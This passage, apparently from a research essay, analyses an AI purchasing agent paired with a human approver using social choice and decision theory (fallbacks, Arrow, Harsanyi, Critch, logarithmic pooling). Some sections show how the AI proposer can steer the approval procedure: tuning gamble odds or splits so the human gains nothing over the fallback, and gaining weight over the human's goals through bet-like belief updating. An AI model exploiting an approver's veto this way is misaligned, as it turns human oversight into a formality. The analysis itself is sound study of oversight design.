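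Let d be the fallback, and let a(x) and h(x) be the values of option x to the AI and the human. Assume that all options are certain and directly available, that there are no ties in the AI's ranking, and that the AI knows what the human will approve. The human approves x if h(x) is at least h(d). The AI proposes its favourite approvable option, or the fallback itself if it likes nothing approvable better. From any menu that includes d, the final action is therefore:

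the option with the highest a(x) among those with h(x) ≥ h(d).

Whether the human approves x depends only on x and d, not on the other options on the menu. We can therefore give the pair a single ranking, with the options the human would approve in the AI's order and all the others tied at the bottom. The pair always picks the highest-ranked available option, as one agent with complete and transitive preferences would.

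For example, suppose supplier A drops its condition and offers A+ to everyone. If A is the fallback, the human will approve A+ but not B, so the pair ranks A+ first, then A, then B. If B is the fallback, the human will approve anything, so the pair ranks the options as the AI does, with B first. Each fallback gives the pair a consistent ranking, but the two rankings differ.

Economists have found the same pattern in individuals. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) proposes a theory of rational choice for people who favour what they already have. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) extends it with a model in which a person's current holding rules out some options, and the person then chooses the one with the highest utility from the rest. The purchasing pair fits this model if the AI's values supply the utility function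 and the human's approval rule determines which options remain.

Under one of the model's axioms, a person who chooses an option from a large menu also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it, as long as the current holding stays the same. The axiom does not restrict how choices change when the holding changes. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment in which about half of the participants chose a good when they started with nothing, while around 90% kept it when they already owned it. Dependence on the fallback is therefore weak evidence that the purchasing pair is two agents, since many individuals' choices depend just as much on what they start with.

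Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* had already combined incomplete preferences with an "inertia assumption" that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Two vetoes also produce inertia, but through conflict between two members, whereas Bewley's theory concerns one person facing uncertainty.

### Gambles

When options include gambles, expected utility theory also requires preferences to satisfy the independence axiom. An agent that prefers y to x must prefer a gamble between y and z to a gamble between x and z at the same odds. Continuing the derivation shows that a pair with a fixed fallback can violate this axiom.

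Suppose the options have these values, with each party using its own scale:

| Option | Value to the AI | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | 0 |
| x | 10 | −1 |
| y | 1 | 3 |
| Even gamble on x and y | 5.5 | 1 |

If the pair has to choose between x, y and the fallback, the human would reject x, so the AI proposes y. If the pair has to choose between y, the gamble and the fallback, the human would approve either y or the gamble, so the AI proposes the gamble. The gamble might be a contract with a wholesaler who fills the order from one of two suppliers at random.

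No expected-utility maximiser makes both choices. If y has a higher utility than x, an even gamble between them has an expected utility halfway between the two, which is lower than y's. By the independence axiom, a pair that prefers y to x should also prefer y to an even gamble between x and y, because y is the same as an even gamble between y and y.

The AI can do even better if it can set the odds. A gamble that gives x with probability w is worth 1 + 9w to the AI and 3 − 4w to the human, who approves it if w is at most 3/4. At w = 3/4, it is worth 7.75 to the AI and 0 to the human, so all the gain over the fallback goes to the AI. If the AI raises w any further, the human rejects the gamble. This violates the continuity axiom, which says roughly that a small enough change in the odds should not turn a better option into a worse one.

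The timing of the veto matters. If the human can still refuse after learning how the gamble turned out, x never goes through. The gamble then gives an even chance of y or the fallback and is worth 0.5 to the AI, so the AI proposes y instead. In general, a pair with this kind of veto maximises the AI's expected utility, counting every outcome the human would reject as the fallback. A cancellation clause in a furniture contract could have this effect, but many risks, such as late delivery, become clear only when it is too late to cancel.

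One might instead say that the pair prefers one option to another only when both members do. The pair then does not rank x against y, because the AI prefers x and the human prefers y. For the same reason, it does not rank the gamble against y. The pair's preferences are therefore incomplete, but they satisfy independence, because if both members prefer y to x, both also prefer a gamble that includes y to the same gamble with x in its place.

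| Description of the pair | Complete? | Transitive? | Satisfies independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences that both members share | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choices with a fixed fallback and approval before the gamble | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choices with a fixed fallback and a veto after the gamble | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Whether a better rule could avoid the vetoes

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem which implies that, under some plausible conditions, no way of combining the AI's ranking with the manager's gives the pair complete and transitive preferences unless one of them dictates. The theorem applies when there are at least three options. Its conditions are that the rule must work for any combination of individual rankings, must put one option above another whenever every member does, and must rank any two options based only on how the members rank those two.

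Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper written in 1969–70, drops the requirement that the group's indifference be transitive. The group may then treat A and B as tied, and B and A+ as tied, while preferring A+ to A. Gibbard proves that the result is what he calls a *liberum veto* oligarchy, in which a fixed set of members get their way whenever they are unanimous, and any disagreement among them leaves the group indifferent. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, drops completeness instead and also arrives at an oligarchy, but there disagreement among the members leaves the options unranked.

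As with the lift pair's judgments, a designer who accepts Arrow's other conditions and wants neither party to be a dictator must give each a veto. Gibbard thinks this is a terrible way to govern a large group, because the slightest controversy paralyses it. The objection has less force for an approval procedure, because an approver is often there to stop the agent from acting.

Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, consider an alternative in which the group's preferences come in degrees. If two members out of three prefer x to y, it is two-thirds true that the group prefers x. With only two members, however, any disagreement makes it half true that the group prefers x, so degrees do not help.

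The fixed fallback gives the pair a complete and transitive ranking without making either member a dictator. It does so by violating Arrow's condition that the pair's ranking of two options depend only on how each member ranks those two. Suppose the AI prefers x to y and the human prefers y to x. If the human considers both better than the fallback, the pair chooses x. If the human comes to think that x, but not y, is worse than the fallback, the pair chooses y, although neither member has changed how it ranks x against y.

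This violation seems fairly harmless. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, interprets Arrow's independence requirement to mean that a group's choice should not depend on its members' preferences about unavailable options. The fallback is always available, so the pair's choice can depend on it without violating that requirement. But whoever sets the fallback then has a lot of influence over what the pair prefers.

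### Decision theory without complete preferences

The standard forms of CDT, EDT and FDT all require an agent to maximise expected utility. A pair does not follow any of them consistently if it chooses y over x but chooses the gamble over y, or if it leaves A and B unranked. Either pair could still follow a more permissive decision theory.

Bales and colleagues argue that incomplete preferences can be rational and that decision theory should accommodate them. Their example is someone who can save either their mother or their father from a disaster and has no preference between the two. If the two options were equally good, learning that free grief counselling is available only if the mother dies should settle the choice, but it would not. They propose that an act is permissible if its result is no worse than that of any alternative, however things turn out. A stronger version requires the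 agent to choose such an act when some of the available acts meet this condition and others do not.

But a principle for one agent with incomplete preferences may not suit two agents who disagree. Suppose one plan is certain to lead to A+, while another has a 60% chance of leading to B and otherwise leads to A. The stronger principle requires the first plan, because A+ is better than A and not worse than B. The manager would agree, but the AI would prefer the second plan, because it saves an average of $3,600 compared with A, while the first saves only $3,000.

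A more cautious approach is to keep both members' values and say that the pair prefers one act to another only if it is better for at least one member and no worse for the other. Similarly, for individuals, Petersen cites a theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley on which a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions, instead of a single pair, can represent a rational agent with incomplete preferences. One can then calculate each member's expected values as CDT, EDT or FDT prescribes.

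The theories still disagree when applied this way. Suppose a pair faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who models the whole pair. The AI wants as much money as possible, while the manager only wants the company to get at least $500,000, which would save it from bankruptcy. Under FDT, both members favour taking one box, because it brings more money on average and raises the company's chance of survival from 1% to 99%. Under CDT, the AI favours taking two boxes, and the manager doesn't object, because the extra $1,000 doesn't affect whether the company survives.

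A pair with different goals and incomplete preferences can therefore still act in ways that FDT recommends and CDT does not. But when its members disagree, as they do about A and B, none of these permissive theories ranks the options. The choice then depends on the fallback and on what the AI proposes.

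## Whether two agents with different beliefs and goals can be merged into one

A designer who wanted the pair to rank every option could replace the AI's and the human's preferences with a single set. The merged agent would have one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, so CDT, EDT and FDT would all apply to it without adjustment. This can still work if the AI and the human differ only in their goals. But if they also have different beliefs, the merged agent can't keep every preference they share unless it ignores either the AI or the human.

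### Different goals and the same probabilities

The foundational result on merging preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Applied to a pair, it has three assumptions:

- The AI, the human and the merged agent all maximise expected utility.
- All three assign the same probabilities to events.
- The merged agent respects unanimity. If both members are indifferent between two options, so is the merged agent, and if both prefer one of them, it does too.

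The merged agent's utility for an outcome o must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant:

U(o) = w × U_AI(o) + v × U_H(o).

In the earlier choice between options x and y, x is worth 10 to the AI and −1 to the human, y is worth 1 to the AI and 3 to the human, and the fallback is worth 0 to both. If the merged agent gives each party's values a weight of one half, x is worth 4.5 and y is worth 2, so it chooses x. An even gamble between x and y is worth 3.25, halfway between the two, so the merged agent satisfies the independence axiom that the pair with a fixed fallback violated. But the human would have vetoed x.

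Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and even "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the two utility scales. If we triple all the human's utilities, they still represent the same preferences, but equal weights now give y the higher score, 5 to 3.5.

The assumption of shared probabilities is restrictive. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) remark in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them. Some differences in belief disappear once the parties share what they know. For example, the manager can tell the AI about supplier B's late delivery.

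Averaging probabilities is a poor substitute for sharing information. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives an example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black, and each person reports the probability that the two of them drew an even number of white balls (none or two). Anyone who drew a white ball reports 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both report 10%, their average is 10%. But each would report 10% only after drawing a white ball, so both drew white and the number is certainly even.

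### Different goals and different probabilities

Now suppose that the AI and the human have shared everything they know and still disagree about an event E. The AI gives E a probability of 0.9, and the human gives it 0.1. The AI proposes a bet that is worth +1 to the AI if E happens and −1 if it doesn't, with the payoffs reversed for the human. The AI expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8. The human, who is 90% confident that E won't happen, also expects 0.8. Refusing is worth 0, so the human approves.

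A merged agent with their average beliefs and average utilities gives E a probability of 0.5. It values both results at 0, because whatever one member gains the other loses, so it expects a utility of 0 from the bet. If taking the bet also lowered each member's utility by 0.1, both would still approve, but the merged agent would refuse.

Unequal weights can solve the problem for this bet, but no choice of weights works for every bet. A merged agent that gives the AI's goal three quarters of the weight, and E a probability of 0.75, values this bet at 0.25. Another bet might affect only the AI's goal, with a gain of 1 if E happens and a loss of 5 if it doesn't. The AI expects 0.4, and the human is indifferent. A third bet might affect only the human's goal, with a gain of 1 if E doesn't happen and a loss of 5 if it does. A merged agent that gives both goals some weight will accept the AI's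 bet only if it considers E more than 5/6 likely, and the human's bet only if it considers E less than 1/6 likely, so it can't accept both. It must therefore either refuse a bet that one member wants and the other doesn't mind, or give one member's goal no weight.

Economists and statisticians have proved several general versions of this result. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assume that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They assume that the group adopts any probability its members share, and that it never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone. They prove that, under these assumptions, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish gave a two-person illustration in 1989.

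Mongin's 1995 theorem covers groups whose members all follow the standard axioms for expected utility with subjective probabilities. If the group must follow the same axioms and adopt every strict preference that all its members share, then under some technical conditions its probabilities or its utilities must be those of a single member. If it must also side with a member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, no group preferences can meet all the requirements. The two one-sided bets show why, since even a group that copied one member's preferences entirely would be indifferent to the bet that only the other member cares about.

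### Agreement for opposite reasons

One reply is that a merged agent need not respect agreements like the bet. Suppose that supplier C will deliver its chairs on time unless it moves its factory abroad, which would make the chairs cheaper but deliveries slower. The AI wants low prices and is 90% sure that C will move. The manager wants punctual deliveries and is 90% sure that C will stay. The AI proposes a long contract with C, and the manager signs. A manager's signature is usually reassuring because a second person has checked the AI's judgement, but this manager signs only because they think the AI's forecast is wrong.

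Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity* and argues that it has no normative force. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope it will end the country's old way of life, while others expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Because their reasons conflict, their agreement does not oblige an outside observer to support the bridge, though the observer may still support it.

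Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They propose that a group should have to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities of all the outcomes involved. Merging is possible under this weaker requirement, but the group's utilities must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. The agent with averaged beliefs and utilities is therefore legitimate, even though it sees no value in the bet.

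This reply is fairly convincing when both members act for the same company, which gains nothing from a bet between its AI and its manager. It is less convincing when the members stake their own resources, because each might reasonably ask why the other's opinion should stop them from taking a risk they both accept. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) report in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that the economist Yves Sprumont keeps the full unanimity requirement and accepts that the group no longer maximises expected utility. A pair in which each member has a veto does much the same when it takes the bet.

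In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) finds that averaged probabilities also fail to fit with learning from evidence. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the first gentleman may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
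| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both then learn that the second gentleman does not have a better weapon. If the group updates its average probabilities, the probability that the first gentleman is stronger becomes 0.50/0.60, or 83%. If the gentlemen update first and the group averages the results, it is 72%. With the group utilities in Dietrich's example, the duel is worth 0.08 on the first calculation and −0.19 on the second, so the group's verdict depends on whether it averages before or after updating.

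Dietrich's solution is to use geometric averages. For two people, this means multiplying their probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. The answer is then 80% in either order. Dietrich proves that a group can satisfy expected utility theory and update correctly, but only if it adds its members' utilities and combines their probabilities geometrically. The proof assumes that group preferences vary continuously with the members' preferences, and that the group respects unanimity when its members have the same beliefs about everything. An AI and its approver could therefore merge into an orthodox rational agent if this agent may overrule them when they agree for different reasons.

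Pivato and Tchouante object to settling beliefs and values with a single theorem, because they regard choosing group probabilities as a question about evidence and choosing group utilities as an ethical question. Their own unanimity condition requires the group's utility to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities but does not determine the group's beliefs. An AI purchasing agent and its manager could then use the AI's price forecasts and the manager's forecasts of late deliveries, which seems more sensible than averaging their forecasts of each.

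Vaguer beliefs don't make merging much easier. Suppose each member has a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and prefers one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, explains that the ranges must overlap for a merged agent to respect every agreement without ignoring anyone. If the AI thinks E is between 50% and 80% likely and the human thinks it is between 70% and 90% likely, the merged agent can use the range from 70% to 80%. Nakamura also proves that if members regard some probabilities in their range as more plausible than others, they must share a most plausible probability. A merger could therefore fail because the AI favours 75% and the human 76%. Even when members share a range, their unanimity may not be genuine. *Reservation of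 Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who have the same set of plausible probabilities but support a reform for conflicting reasons.

### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

The approach in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) respects agreements between people with different beliefs. Critch asks how a machine should act for two people if its policy must be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for the other. Each person judges the policies by their own beliefs.

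In Critch's example, a robot can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it. Each person values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this policy to splitting the cake. But an agent with their average beliefs and utilities would split the cake, because it values the policy at 15 and splitting at 20.

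A robot that sees the cake and then adds up Alice's and Bob's expected utilities with fixed weights cannot follow the policy they both prefer. Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy instead maximises, at each step:

w × P_A(observations) × E_A(U_A) + v × P_B(observations) × E_B(U_B).

Here w and v are the starting weights. P_A(observations) is the probability Alice assigned to what the robot has seen, given its actions, and E_A(U_A) is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way. If w and v are equal and the cake looks red, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes nine to one, so Alice gets the cake. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the ratio would never change, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

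*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this process to settling a bet. The parties bet influence over the machine, so whoever predicts better gains more say over its goals as well as its forecasts. This could be dangerous when the parties are an AI and its human approver. If their goals start with equal weight, and the AI gives a probability of 0.8 to each of ten events that happen while the human gives each 0.6, the AI's goal ends up with about 18 times the weight of the human's.

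A cautious human does not have to accept such a deal. Critch assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so each expects to gain from the deal. If the human thinks the AI is the better forecaster, they can adopt its probabilities, and the weights then do not change.

Critch also proves that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best policy for an imaginary agent who believes that a coin toss, weighted by w and v, has already selected one of two worlds. In one, Alice's beliefs are accurate and her utility function is the right one to maximise, while in the other the same is true of Bob's. The merged pair is therefore close to a UDT agent with a single prior. Scoring whole policies by the starting weights leads to the same behaviour as shifting the weights after each observation.

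But this prior is strange, because the imaginary agent takes a red cake as evidence that Alice's wishes are the right ones to satisfy. In Dai's examples, the agent is uncertain about facts and keeps the same utility function throughout. Critch calls the coin a fiction. Neither Alice nor Bob believes in it, and its odds come from bargaining rather than evidence.

The pair also has to keep to its policy, just as an agent following UDT hands over $100 after losing a coin toss. If the cake turns out to look green, Alice would rather split it than let Bob have it all, and a veto would let her stop him from getting it. A human who approves each action separately has such a veto, so they can't credibly offer the AI this kind of deal, although a human who approves a whole policy in advance can. Critch's model also assumes a clear divide between the machine and its environment. Critch warns that this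 assumption is inappropriate for machines that others can copy or simulate, which may face problems like Newcomb's. The resemblance to UDT therefore has not been shown to extend to the cases where UDT matters most.

### Agreeing on a procedure instead

Even people with the same beliefs may have reason not to merge. Suppose Alice and Bob now value cake in proportion to its size. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives every cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all ways of dividing the cake, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to Bob. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whom the agent will serve, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out. An expected-utility maximiser also never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, so it can't value the toss for being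 fair.

Defenders of merging can reply that the example relies on an unusual kind of utility. With Critch's original numbers, equal weights favour splitting the cake, by 40 to 30, because the second half is worth less than the first. Critch's results also imply that if two agents with the same beliefs bargain to a Pareto-optimal policy, that policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

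The harder problem is finding out what the utilities are. Usually the only way is to ask people, and Alice may get more cake by exaggerating how much she wants it. Critch acknowledges that people might also misreport their beliefs or overstate how well they would do without an agreement.

*Coalitional agency* is an alternative in which the members keep their own goals and bargain over a procedure for making decisions. Ideally the procedure is incentive-compatible, meaning each member does best by following it honestly. In the best-known example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Members could also vote, or each take charge of one type of decision.

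Propose-and-approve is a procedure of this kind. In a single round, the human has no reason to be dishonest, because they do best by approving exactly those proposals that are better than the fallback. But nearly all the gain can go to the AI, as it did when the AI set the odds of a gamble. If the pair has $6,000 to divide between the AI's goal and the human's, and neither goal gets anything if the human rejects the proposal, the AI can propose $5,999 for its own goal and still get approval. If the AI instead had to divide the money into two parts and let the human choose one, it would do best to divide it equally.

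A pair that adopts such a procedure need not have beliefs or goals as a group, so it may not be an agent to which a decision theory applies. So far, supporters of coalitional agency only conjecture that more elaborate procedures could avoid this problem. For example, the members might trade in a prediction market, whose prices would serve as the group's beliefs, and vote on its goals.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit calls for a new mathematical theory in which a group and its members are objects of the same type. Kulveit does not count a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract. A review posted with the essay suggests testing whether a group acts with a single intention by checking whether its joint choice is uniquely best for some utility function and some beliefs. Two people who each toss a coin to choose heads or tails fail this test as a pair, because some fixed pair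 of choices does at least as well as tossing, whatever utilities one assigns to the four possible results.

### Mergers that benefit both members

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats a group and its members as the same type of object. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The distribution describes both what the agent predicts and what it favours, so the agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper develops this theory to study conflicting tendencies inside neural networks, not an AI with a human approver.

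To combine agents, Lee and colleagues use logarithmic pooling, which is the same rule as Dietrich's geometric averaging. With weights β and 1 − β, the merged distribution P is:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β × P₂(o)^(1−β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Member i benefits from the merger if its expected welfare under P is higher than under its own distribution:

E_P(log P_i) > E_{P_i}(log P_i).

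If only two outcomes are possible, two members with different distributions cannot both benefit, because the pooled probability always lies between theirs. If the first member gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.6, the merger shifts probability towards the outcome the first member disfavours. Both members lose if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as in the bet about E.

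With three or more outcomes, both members can benefit. Suppose that the AI and the human both strongly favour renewing with supplier A but have different second choices:

| | Renew with A | Switch to B | Switch to C | Each member's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
| Human alone | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
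| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |

Logarithmic pooling lowers the combined probability of outcomes that only one member favours, which raises the probability of the outcome they both like. Linear pooling, the ordinary average, makes both members worse off in this case. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are, and they compare it to letting a randomly chosen member decide. For some sets of agents, though, even logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone, whatever positive weights are used.

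The impossibility result for two outcomes concerns the outcomes the pair can reach, so it does not apply merely because the approver has two possible verdicts. A manager who can only say yes or no may still help choose among dozens of suppliers, and each possible final contract is a separate outcome. The result would apply if only two contracts were possible.

Lee and colleagues compare the merger with what each member would get by acting alone, choosing at random from its own distribution. But an approver's alternative to merging is the fallback, which may be better than acting alone. In the table, the human's welfare from a certain renewal is the logarithm of 0.9, or about −0.105. If renewal is the fallback, the human does better by vetoing everything than by joining a merger that benefits both members by Lee and colleagues' definition.
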